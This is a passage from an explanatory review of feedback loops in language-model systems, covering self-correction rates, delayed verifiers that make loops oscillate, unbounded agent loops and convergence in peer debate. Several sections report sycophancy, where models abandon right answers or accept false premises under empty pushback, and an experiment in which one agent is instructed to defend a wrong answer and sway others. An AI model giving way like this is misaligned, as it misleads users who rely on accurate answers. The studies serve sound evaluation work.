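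They then forced each model to end its existing reasoning with a readable answer. This removed a median of 71% of the apparent effect that the readable answers could not explain. Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, seemed to gain up to 27.5 points from revision, but the gain was exactly zero among answers that were readable both before and after revision. Unreadable answers were very common in those runs, so the runs are weak evidence about large models in general. Still, some of the c and w in other studies may reflect format, and developers should check for this before trusting either rate.

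### Do the rates stay constant?

The formula also assumes that c and w stay constant from round to round, which fails if some mistakes are much easier to fix than others. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Of its 40 mistakes, it has a 40% chance per round of fixing each of 20 and can never fix the other 20. The first round fixes 8 of the 40, so the measured c is 20%, and with w = 0 the formula predicts an eventual accuracy of 100%. But as the fixable mistakes run out, the measured c falls to 15% in the second round and 10.6% in the third, and accuracy levels off at 80%.

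Program repair seems to work much like this. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) tracked GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over up to ten attempts to fix programs that failed their tests. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. Recovery therefore depended mostly on whether the model was capable of solving the task. The first repair accounted for 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed. About 38% of the programs that never recovered stayed exactly the same through all ten attempts.

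How well repeated correction works also depends on the kind of mistake. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, but errors of logic and algorithm remained difficult to fix.

Predictions based on average rates can also become less accurate when the mix of questions changes. Reitich had a Mistral model solve arithmetic problems again after reading a solution by Llama 3.2, and used the measured rates to predict its accuracy on new problems. Predictions from the average rates were off by 0.8 points when the new problems had the same mix of difficulty, but by 7.1 points on average when they all came from a single difficulty level. Estimating the rates separately for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

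The formula treats all right answers alike and all wrong answers alike, regardless of how the loop reached them. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, provide a good test of this assumption. They took 40 human-written programs, some correct and some not, for each of 20 programming problems, and told a model to find and fix bugs for up to 100 rounds. The model saw only the current program, without test results or history.

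When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrote the whole file each time, runs that started from a correct program had an average c of 0.3% and w of 1.5%, which implies a limit of about 17%. Runs that started from an incorrect program had rates of 0.4% and 0.5%, which implies a limit of about 44%. The rates therefore depend on more than whether the current program is correct. The prompts contained no history, so the difference must come from the programs themselves. The model may respond quite differently to a correct program written by a person than to one it has just repaired.

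In some runs at temperature 0, the loop alternated forever between a correct program and an incorrect one. The two-rate model describes the average over many programs, so it doesn't distinguish such a cycle from random changes.

Reitich tested the same assumption over two successive steps with different models. Combining each step's effect on accuracy predicted the joint effect fairly well on average, but for one group of problems a predicted probability was off by 13 percentage points.

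Rates can also drift because the mix of remaining answers changes. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a model checked each of its answers and revised the ones it rejected. Over the rounds, it got worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop, probably because it had already accepted the ones that were easy to recognise. Overall, the loop still fixed more answers than it spoiled.

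Showing the model its earlier attempts is another way to add memory, but it did not help with program repair. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, including the full history did not significantly change the overall recovery rate, and it lowered the rate by 7.5 points on the hardest set of problems. With the history, nearly half of the programs that never recovered stayed the same for all ten attempts. This agrees with the earlier finding that models often repeat drafts they can see in the conversation.

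These failures are compatible with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose loops ran for only five rounds and whose accuracy had little room to change on many questions. A formula fitted to the first round can predict accuracy well for five rounds and still be wrong about accuracy after a hundred.

### Lowering the corruption rate

The easiest way to avoid losing accuracy is to make the model less likely to change its answers. Liu and Meng tried a "verify-first" prompt, which asks the model to check an answer before revising it. For GPT-4o mini, the prompt reduced w from 2% to 0% and turned a 6.2-point loss in accuracy into a 0.2-point gain. A w of 2% can lower accuracy by at most 2 points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt made almost no difference to models that rarely changed correct answers to wrong ones.

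With w at 0, any c above 0 should eventually bring accuracy to 100%, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy barely improved. The prompt stopped the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones but didn't make it better at fixing mistakes. Liu and Meng think that raising c probably requires training.

Wang-Lin and colleagues found a similar trade-off inside a model. In Qwen2.5 7B, they identified a pattern of internal activity that tracked whether the model judged a program to be buggy. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing. It kept every correct program and fixed none of the incorrect ones, so c and w both became 0. In CyberCorrect, Wu and colleagues call spoiling right answers "overshoot", but here the cause is a false alarm rather than too strong a correction of a real error.

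A better approach is to revise only the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a check flags a share h of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, and the model revises only those. If the flagged answers are otherwise typical, the two rates become hc and fw, and the limit becomes

p* = hc / (hc + fw)

In the first example, c = 0.20 and w = 0.05 gave a limit of 80%. Adding a check with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1 raises the limit to 97%. The loop converges a little more slowly because some wrong answers go unrevised in each round.

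A model's own confidence is often too weak a signal for deciding which answers to revise. Chen and colleagues tested several confidence measures and found only one combination of model and task where selective revision looked marginally worthwhile. The smallest models made many mistakes but could not identify which answers were wrong, while the more capable ones had little to gain from revision.

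Larger models also have trouble picking out the right answer from their own attempts. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), models had eight tries at each of 86 competition mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 mini got at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but chose a right one on only 41.9%.

A detector trained to spot errors can better protect right answers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes one that reads a model's internal activity. It flagged 178 wrong answers and 22 right ones, and the model was then told that the step looked suspicious. With most wordings of that message, the model kept all 22 right answers, but even with the best wording it fixed only 11.8% of the wrong ones. So w was close to 0, but c was low.

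### Checks from outside the model

An outside check can both lower w and raise c by showing which answers to revise and what is wrong with them. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues concluded in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) that self-correction works well when such feedback is available and reliable. They found no earlier work showing success on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model alone. Stav's results suggest that newer models can correct themselves without outside help on some tasks, mostly those where they can check the answer themselves.

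In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated reasoning problems into a logic programming language and a solver ran the programs. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revision and 78.0% when the models could revise their programs.

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly such gains run out. It tested five programming tools with three models, allowing up to ten repairs. Each loop stopped once the program passed its checks, so passing programs were never revised and w was 0. If c had stayed constant, every tool's success rate would have approached 100%, but the rates levelled off at a different point for each tool. Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs. In a tool that translates code, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 32% on average, the second raised it by 1.5%, and the last did not raise it.

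The first repair succeeds partly because the model receives information it lacked earlier. Kiecker and colleagues ran one tool both with and without the tests in its first prompt. The first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6% when the prompt included the tests, and by 871% when the model saw the test results only during repair. The second repair added 0.7% with the tests and 11% without them, and from the sixth repair on, neither version gained more than 0.4% per repair. A high c in the first round may therefore mean only that the original prompt left something out.

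Even a reliable checking program can set the limit too low. The formula for p* assumes that each round gives a check a new chance of catching each mistake, but a set of tests misses the same mistakes every time. Once a wrong program passes the tests, it leaves the loop, so c is 0 for that program in every later round.

Extra information can also do harm. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs without telling it that they already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when the prompt also included material written by a Mistral model. This experiment could only measure w, so it doesn't show whether the same material would help fix failing programs.

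The effect depends on which model is helping which. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 and Mistral the same 500 arithmetic problems, then had each solve them again after reading the other's solution:

| Model solving again | Solution supplied by | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8%, 67.4% |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6%, 85.2% |

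Llama changed more correct answers to wrong ones than it had originally got wrong, so its accuracy would have fallen even if it had fixed every mistake. The weaker model's accuracy improved a great deal with help from the stronger one, ending slightly above what Llama had reached alone.

### Training for self-correction

Training can change these rates. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction became possible with large-scale fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on examples of the behaviour they want. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed S2R, a method that teaches self-correction with less data, to make less powerful models better at reasoning. It starts by training models on examples of checking and correcting their own work.

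Models trained to reason at length before answering also seem to make better use of repeated feedback. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over the rounds, while ordinary models soon levelled off. In Liu and Meng's experiments, the reasoning model o3-mini improved the most. These models differ from the others in many ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of this training.

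A developer can measure both rates by scoring the same questions before and after revision, ideally on questions like those the system will face. But if 95 of 100 first answers are right, only the 5 wrong ones can be used to estimate c. A test that size may be enough to show that revision does damage, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how many mistakes the model can fix.

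## When does late or excessive correction make a loop oscillate?

Most of the loops described so far wait for their critic: the generator revises a draft only after the critic has judged that same draft. Some systems don't wait. A group of agents may keep exchanging claims while a slower fact-checker works through what they said earlier. Developers who retrain a model because of a monitor's alerts are responding to how it behaved weeks before. If the correction lags l rounds behind the state it acts on, the one-equation loop becomes

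e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t − l)

With l = 0 this is the undelayed loop, which is stable for k between 0 and 2. A delay lowers the upper limit.

Suppose a draft is 10 words too long, k is 0.5, and the critic's reports arrive five rounds late. The first edit cuts 5 words, and the second brings the draft to the right length. But the next four edits still respond to reports on the original draft, so each cuts another 5 words, leaving the draft 20 words short. The seventh edit cuts 2.5 more, because the latest report describes the draft after the first edit, when it was 5 words too long.

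| Round | k = 0.5, no delay | k = 0.5, five rounds late | k = 0.2, five rounds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.16 | −20 | −2 |
| 8 | 0.04 | −22.5 | −4.8 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | −7.5 | −6.0 |
| 17 | under 0.01 | 46.3 | −0.4 |
| 23 | under 0.01 | −36.3 | 3.4 |
| 27 | under 0.01 | −94.7 | 1.9 |

In the middle column, each swing is about twice as large as the one before. A rule that rolled back to the best draft would choose the one from round 2, but the critic's report on that draft doesn't arrive until round 7. With k = 0.2 the loop also overshoots, but each swing is about 0.6 times as large as the last, so the error shrinks toward zero.

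### The ceiling on correction strength

To find where growth begins, try a solution of the form e(t) = zᵗ, where z is a complex number. The size of z is the factor by which the error grows each round, and its angle θ is how far the error moves through its cycle. Substituting zᵗ into the equation gives

k = zˡ(1 − z)

The loop is stable if every solution z of this equation lies inside the unit circle, meaning that its absolute value is below one. At k = 0 the solutions are 0 and 1. A small positive k moves the solution at 1 inward, which makes the loop stable. As k increases, the loop stays stable until a solution reaches the circle.

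On the circle, zˡ has size 1 and angle lθ, while 1 − z has size 2 sin(θ/2) and angle (θ − π)/2. Since k is a positive real number, the two angles must cancel:

lθ + (θ − π)/2 = 0, so θ = π/(2l + 1)

The sizes then give the ceiling:

k = 2 sin(θ/2) = 2 sin(π/(4l + 2))

The angles could also add up to a full turn, but only at a larger θ and therefore a larger k. Itkin, whose paper on delayed verification supplied the earlier model of agents that share beliefs, proves that solutions cross the circle only outward, so the loop does not become stable again at a higher k.

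| Delay l | Ceiling on k | Rounds per full cycle at the ceiling | Largest k without overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 14 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 42 | 0.035 |

For long delays the ceiling is close to π/(2l + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the largest correction that keeps the loop stable. The last column is the maximum of zˡ(1 − z) for z between 0 and 1. Above that value, no solution is a positive real number, and the error has to change sign. The loop overshoots but still settles over a wide range between the two limits, so a developer who sees a few swings would have to check whether the later ones are smaller.

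The delay l counts only the revisions made while the critic is working. If the generator waits for the critic, even an hour-long critique adds nothing to l. In a fast loop that doesn't wait, a critique that takes one minute may arrive ten rounds late.

The formula assumes that k and l stay constant, which is unlikely for language models. A cruder limit holds if they vary. Suppose each revision removes some fraction of an error from at most l rounds ago, and the fraction always lies between a fixed positive minimum and k. The old error differs from the present one by at most l edits, each no larger than k times the largest recent error, so the error converges to zero whenever k × l is below one. For a delay of five rounds, this allows any k below 0.2, compared with below 0.285 when k and l are constant.

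### Why a late correction feeds the swing

A delay is not passive, as the alternating signal showed earlier, and the stored energy V = e²/2 shows what that costs the loop. The edit is now −k e(t − l), so each round changes V by

−k e(t) e(t − l) + k² e(t − l)²/2

Without a delay, the first term is never positive, so the correction always removes energy. A delay makes the term positive whenever the error has changed sign since the critic measured it, and the correction then pushes the draft further from the target.

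In a steady oscillation that advances by angle θ each round, the product e(t) e(t − l) averages cos(lθ) times the mean squared error, so drain and gain balance when k = 2 cos(lθ). At θ = π/(2l + 1), this equals 2 sin(π/(4l + 2)), the same ceiling as before. With a delay of five rounds, cos(lθ) is 0.14, so the late correction drains only 14% as much energy as an immediate one would, and the ceiling falls to 14% of its undelayed value.

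### A late verifier in a group of agents

Itkin's paper (June 2026, revised September) extends this analysis to its network of agents and correctors. Each agent moves toward its neighbours' beliefs and now also receives a correction based on its own error l rounds ago.

The agents' errors can be split into patterns, called modes, that evolve independently. Each follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) − k x(t − l)

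where a is the share of the pattern that would survive one round of discussion without the verifier. A disagreement between two close neighbours fades quickly, so its a is small. An error that a whole cluster shares, far from any corrector, fades slowly and has an a near 1.

If communication between the agents is immediate but verification is two rounds late, the ceiling on correction strength k for each pattern is the positive solution of k² + ak = 1. The ceiling is 0.78 for a = 0.5 and 0.65 for a = 0.9, and it approaches 0.618 as a approaches 1. Since the verifier applies the same strength to every pattern, the slowest pattern sets the limit for the network. Adding correctors can speed up the slowest pattern but never slow it, so it never lowers the ceiling.

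If messages between agents are also late, by the same l rounds as the verifier, the ceiling of 2 sin(π/(4l + 2)) applies to the sum of the two pulls, 1 − a from the discussion and k from the verifier, and the fastest pattern sets the limit. Unequal delays can be less stable than equal ones. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) described equal delays as the most unstable case in the abstract of its first version, but its revision gives a counterexample. With a discussion pull of 0.1 and a correction strength of 0.784, the swings shrink by about 6% per round if both delays are one round, but grow by about 6% per round if messages are immediate and verification is two rounds late.

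Delay doesn't change where a stable loop settles, so in the one-equation loop a steady push of 1 still leaves an error of 1/k. But a delay lowers the largest k that keeps the loop stable. With a delay of five rounds, k must stay below 0.285, so an error of at least 3.5 remains, compared with 1 for an undelayed loop at k = 1. A slow verifier therefore makes the group less accurate even when its developers have chosen a stable correction strength.

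Itkin also simulated a ten-agent network in which the correction levels off at a maximum size for large errors, so oscillations stay bounded. For delays of one, two and three rounds, lasting oscillation first appeared at 1.017 times the predicted ceiling, the first value tested above it.

### Do language models show the effect?

In Itkin's clearest experiment with language models, ordinary code computed the corrections. Three agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions over 22 states. The code had the true value, subtracted half of an agent's error from that agent's current estimate, and passed on the result as a suggestion. It used either the current error or the error from five rounds earlier, and these two versions are the k = 0.5 loops in the first table. The agents had instructions to follow the suggestion and their peers, and to use no outside knowledge.

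Itkin counted a run as overshooting when the group's average was clearly too low at one point and clearly too high at another. With the long lag, 58% of runs overshot for Mistral Nemo 12B and 96% to 100% did for the other five models. With no lag, 4% of runs overshot for Phi-4 and none did for the rest. For the largest model, Qwen3.6 35B, the error varied almost five times as much with the long lag.

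So language models can pass on a late correction accurately enough for the loop to overshoot. But the experiment used a prescribed correction rule, so it doesn't establish that a model checking facts would follow a similar one. The runs were also too short to distinguish lasting oscillation from swings that would have died out.

A separate September 2026 study of 400 factual questions came closer to ordinary use. Three agents answered each question over 48 states alongside four others that always gave wrong answers. A verifier, another copy of the same Qwen model, commented on either the current answers or those from five rounds earlier. Itkin measured how much the share of wrong answers fluctuated in the second half of each run.

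The results don't show whether the longer lag increased or reduced the fluctuation, because agents often declined to answer and a refusal is neither true nor false. Itkin therefore calculated the lowest and highest values the effect could take, however the refusals were scored. On 200 questions from the PsiloQA dataset, the longer lag could have changed the fluctuation by between −0.21 and +0.21. On 200 from TruthfulQA, the range was −0.14 to +0.13. The share of right answers was about one percentage point higher with the late verifier on both datasets, a difference that could be due to chance.

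These findings are weaker than those in the paper's first abstract, where Itkin wrote that experiments on five open models had confirmed the predicted oscillations and that grounding answers in evidence eliminated them. In the revision, Itkin withdrew both conclusions and corrected an indexing error. Runs labelled with delays of 1 and 6 had actual delays of 0 and 5. The error mattered for one set of runs with k = 1.5, which Itkin had classed as unstable. That value is above the ceiling of 1 for a delay of one round, but below the ceiling of 2 for no delay.

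The claim about grounding rested on the idea that a group's factual error cannot fall below zero, so a late correction cannot overshoot. Itkin's revised analysis confirms this when nothing adds new errors, but the error can still cycle when something does. With k = 1, a delay of one round, a cap of 2 on each correction and 1 unit of new error each round, the error runs 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and then repeats.

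### Conflicting requirements

A loop can also oscillate with no delay and a perfectly accurate critic, if no output would satisfy the critic. Zhang (2026), in *Harness as an Asset*, gave GPT-4o-mini such a problem. A self-driving car is travelling at 120 km/h when heavy rain cuts its sensor range to 30 metres, and the model must choose the speed the car should reach in five seconds. That speed must be at most 55 km/h for the car to be able to stop within 30 metres, but at least 84 km/h to avoid braking so hard that traffic behind might hit it.

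A program checked each answer, and the loop added any error message to the next prompt. All 20 runs oscillated, and after five rounds none had found a valid answer or reported the conflict. In the first round, 14 runs chose 55 km/h. In the second, 15 chose 84 km/h, and in the third, 15 chose 55 km/h. This pattern continued in the remaining rounds. About a fifth of the runs also tried other speeds, such as 70 km/h.

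Each edit fully corrected the fault the program had reported but created the other one. A gentler correction might have stopped the oscillation, but only by settling on a compromise such as 70 km/h, at which the car breaks both rules. The right response is to report that no speed satisfies both rules, and a smaller k cannot produce that response.

Stronger models can do this, at least with help. In a second problem, Zhang asked for chemical reactor settings that meet seven requirements. Three of the requirements can't all be met at once, though any two of them can. Claude Haiku 4.5 could call an exact checking program, but in all 20 runs it used up its eight rounds moving between settings that gave too little product and settings that gave too much impurity. Claude Opus 4, reasoning at length and using the same checker, identified the three conflicting requirements in all 20 runs, after about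 three rounds on average, but it never identified them without the checker.

All three models are more than a year old. Zhang also didn't run the simple feedback loop on a solvable version of the driving problem, so the experiment doesn't show how often such loops oscillate when a valid answer exists but is hard to find.

### Answers that change when challenged

Unlike the feedback in the seesaw, a challenge such as "Are you sure?" carries almost no information, yet it often changes a model's answer. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives way to a user at the expense of accuracy. In a correction loop, a critic that objects to every draft could have the same effect.

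Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The correction and corruption rates below are new calculations from their counts.

| Model | "Are you sure?": c | "Are you sure?": w | "You are wrong!": c | "You are wrong!": w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23% | 1% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14% | 7% | 16% | 71% |
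| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 54% | 16% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9% | 8% | 14% | 19% |

GPT-5.2 gave up 72 of its 133 right answers when asked whether it was sure, but only 30 when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving up 9 of its 131 right answers when asked whether it was sure and 93 when told it was wrong. How often each model gives up right answers depends on how it is challenged, so a developer can't rely on a single measurement.

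In the worst cases, the rates suggest drift toward wrong answers more than oscillation. If GPT-5.2 kept the same rates under repeated questioning, which nobody tested, its accuracy would settle at about 14%, because it would often abandon right answers and seldom return to them. Under pushback, two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) similarly abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise reports that empty challenges turn right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question, however, a model that always gave way would alternate between the two answers for as long as the challenges continued.

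Some newer models still change their answers when challenged. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Because models sometimes change their answers unchallenged, they compared each challenge with a control in which the model was only asked to answer again. On 240 moral questions, a user's fairly confident statement of the opposite view raised the rate of switching by 25.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 38.1 for GPT-5-mini. A mild objection that named no alternative raised it by only 4.0 and 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the objection had the larger effect, 21.7 points against 13.1. Neither challenge had an effect on Claude Opus 5.

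The effects were about 40 points larger on questions where the model's repeated answers were nearly evenly split than on questions where they were all the same. In a loop, an empty objection can therefore most easily overturn the drafts that most need a useful critic.

Some switches are real corrections. In Huang and Zhang's tests with arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its working in 15% of replies when simply asked again, and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies that showed working under those challenges ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually showed no working when challenged, and 98% of its replies without working switched answers. When challenged with a stated opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. A challenge can therefore raise c in one model and w in another, and counting switches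 would not distinguish the two effects.

Small changes in wording also affect such measurements. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that naming a specific answer in the objection made three small open models adopt the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often. Moving an instruction about reply format from the objection to the original question made one model give way more often and another less often.

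Models also give in more often when a mistaken user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play such a user for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the last reply. On questions with a false premise, four commercial models had accepted the premise in 25% to 51% of conversations by the fifth turn and in 65% to 97% by the twenty-fifth. GPT-5.6 Terra resisted best and Gemini 3.1 Pro worst. These figures include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model did not state the correct position even in its first reply. On questions that assumed a stereotype, the range rose from 0–41% to 20–62%.

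When models with visible reasoning gave way, their reasoning still included the correct position in 50% to 89% of those replies. A model may therefore have the information it needs to switch back. It is unknown whether it would, because Tang and colleagues ended each conversation the first time the model gave way, and Saadat and Nemzer challenged each answer only once.

### Loops without a limit

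A loop that never settles does limited harm if the software stops it after a few rounds. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for agent programs that lack such a limit. They built a tool that reads code without running it and flags loops that can keep calling a model or a tool indefinitely. The tool flagged 74 loops among 6,549 public projects. The researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects (about 0.7% of those searched).

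The most common kind, with 17 cases, was a retry after a failure. In one project, a planner keeps asking a model for a plan until the reply has the right format. Another 16 loops continue for as long as the model requests tools, and 14 are conversations between agents with no limit on turns. An assistant published by Nvidia adds the words "Respond with a real output" whenever the model returns an empty reply, then tries again, without counting the attempts. In 19 of the 68 cases, the conversation also grows with every pass, so it could eventually exceed the model's maximum input length.

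These loops could run forever, though no one observed them doing so. Most would usually end after a pass or two, when the model returns something usable. But stopping depends on the model's output, so nothing ends the loop if the model keeps failing.

The true share of projects with this fault is probably higher than 0.7%. Hou and colleagues also ran two general-purpose AI tools on only 264 of the projects, and when they checked the locations those tools flagged, they found seven unbounded loops that their own tool had missed. Some programs set a limit in the wrong place. For example, a cap on one agent's turns does not stop an outer loop that restarts the agent each time an evaluator rejects its work.

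## Do models that debate as peers converge, and on the truth?

Peer debate has no critic steering the models toward a target, so the group moves toward the truth only if the models' own arguments lead it there. Researchers have long modelled discussion among people as a similar loop, and two of these models of human discussion predict where it should settle.

### Averaging and stubbornness

In the DeGroot model, each agent holds a belief between 0 and 1, such as its probability that a claim is true. Every round, it replaces this belief with a weighted average of the beliefs it can see. If every agent can influence every other, at least indirectly, and each gives some weight to its own current belief, their beliefs approach one shared value. That value depends on the agents' starting beliefs and how much influence each one has, not on whether the claim is true.

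The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds a pull back toward each agent's starting belief:

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ bᵢ(0) + (1 − γᵢ) × (weighted average of the beliefs that agent i sees in round t)

The number γᵢ is the agent's stubbornness. At 0 the agent follows the DeGroot model, and at 1 it never moves.

Suppose two agents read only each other. Agent A starts with a belief of 0.9 and a stubbornness of 0.1, and agent B starts with a belief of 0.2 and a stubbornness of 0.6. Then

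A(t+1) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 B(t)

B(t+1) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 A(t)

A disturbance to A reaches B at 0.4 times its size and returns to A at 0.9 times that. The loop gain is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is less than 1, so the small-gain theorem guarantees that disturbances stay bounded.

| Round | A's belief | B's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
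| 4 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Limit | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The beliefs swing at first because neither agent gives any weight to its own latest belief. They settle near B's starting belief, which makes up 89% of the group's final average. The average belief fell from 0.55 to 0.28, so the debate helped if the claim is false and did harm if it is true.

Stubbornness damps the loop. Without it, the loop gain would be 1 and these two agents would swap beliefs forever. If they also gave some weight to their own current beliefs, they would settle on a shared value, but a disturbance that raised both beliefs by 0.1 would never fade. With a stubbornness of 0.1 each, the disturbance would shrink by 10% per round. The effect of a 0.02 push in every round would level off at 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 instead of driving both beliefs to the end of the scale. But this damping pulls each agent toward its starting belief, whether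 or not that belief was right.

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) give the matching condition for larger groups in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*. The beliefs converge if the matrix that updates them each round has a spectral radius below one. In the two-agent example, the spectral radius is √0.36 = 0.6.

### How well do the equations fit language models?

The best evidence for the Friedkin-Johnsen model comes from Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. They ran ten-round discussions with six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. In each round, every agent reported a probability for each possible answer, and one agent was instructed to keep defending a wrong answer. The agents were not given the equations, which the team fitted afterwards. The fit explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the reported beliefs, depending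 on the language model and the task. When fitted only to data through round seven, the equations still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds.

These figures probably make the model look better than it is. A belief that stays at 0.8 is easy to predict, and Abedini and colleagues note that most discussions settle in fewer than ten rounds. A rule that predicted no change might also have done well in the last three rounds.

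Predicting the changes in belief is a harder test. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, ran it on three open models. Groups of three copies of the same model diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms over five rounds. The Friedkin-Johnsen model explained 30% to 37% of the variation in belief changes in the runs it was fitted to, but only 4% to 12% in other runs.

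Both classic models also imply that no belief can leave the range of the starting beliefs, since an average always lies between the lowest and highest values being averaged. With Llama 3.1 70B, however, an agent's probability for the right disease rose more than 0.10 above every starting value in 77% of runs, and in one case it climbed from 0.60 to 0.93. The share of runs with such a rise was 23% for Qwen3 32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b.

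Smaller excursions mean little. With a threshold of 0.02, about 75% of runs left the range for all three models, and random variation could explain much of that figure. Each run has 15 later values and only 3 starting ones. If all 18 were independent draws from the same distribution, the highest value would be a later one 83% of the time.

Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each agent has a hidden "anchor", a belief that keeps pulling on it but may differ from its first answer. For Llama, adding anchors raised the share of variation explained in new runs from about 5% to 44%. Adding them made no real difference for Qwen and made the predictions much worse for gpt-oss, so the anchor may be peculiar to Llama. A loop with anchors can still be stable, but it can settle outside the starting range, and the point where it settles need not be the truth. The Llama groups ended on the right diagnosis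 in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found larger departures in eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters). In each test, a model was given a conversation in which it had already stated a probability for a claim. It then saw a peer's probability and gave a new one. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new probabilities fell outside the range between the model's first probability and the peer's.

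Some of this is unrelated to the peer, because the models' answers also drifted when no peer spoke. If we count only the updates that left the range against this drift, the share falls to between 4% and 13% for seven of the models and to 38% for the smallest. When the two beliefs differed by at least 0.3, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer. No averaging rule can produce such a move, because that would require a negative weight.

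Drift can determine what a group ends up believing. Dhayalkar ran groups of twelve agents for eight rounds and included common myths among the claims. The average belief in the false claims ended at 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.79 for Gemma 3 4B, but at 0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured updates, four of the eight models reached confident agreement on false claims. In control terms, drift pushes on beliefs in every round, and these groups had too little damping to contain it.

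Bause and colleagues fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to debates between copies of GPT-5.4 mini and found that the agents' stubbornness and influence varied from question to question, with more confident agents tending to have more influence. The equations can therefore describe a finished debate well, but an engineer could not rely on the resulting loop gain for the next question.

### Can one stubborn agent take over?

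In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, if one agent never changes its mind and the others have zero stubbornness, they all eventually adopt its belief, as long as its influence reaches them. The agent needs no expertise or special reputation. If the others have some stubbornness, the group settles on a compromise instead.

Abedini and colleagues tested this with groups of six agents. They used questions that the group answered correctly when no attacker was present, and measured how often the attacker turned another agent's right answer into a wrong one by round ten. This happened 65% of the time when all messages passed through the attacker, 33% when all agents could read each other's messages, and 24% when the attacker could reach the others only through a central agent.

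Dhayalkar's results seem to contradict this. In the simulations, fixing the beliefs of up to 10% of the agents moved the group's final average by at most 0.15, though it often prevented agreement. The network's layout also had little effect. In the real groups of twelve, changing it moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved that belief by up to 0.82.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Abedini's attackers wrote arguments and rebutted objections, while Dhayalkar's simulated agents responded the way models had responded to short messages built from templates. The layout in Abedini's experiment also determined how many agents the attacker could reach directly, so layout may matter much less in a group with no attacker.

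### Do near-identical debates end alike?

If the weights in the Friedkin-Johnsen model are fixed, every final belief is an average of the starting beliefs. Two debates that start with almost the same beliefs must then end with almost the same beliefs.

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy problems for 20 rounds and choose among three options. With Qwen2.5 7B, they removed all randomness, so repeating a debate reproduced it exactly. They then gave the committee 20 versions of each of 12 problems, differing only in phrasing or formatting. For most of the problems, debates on different versions moved apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed.

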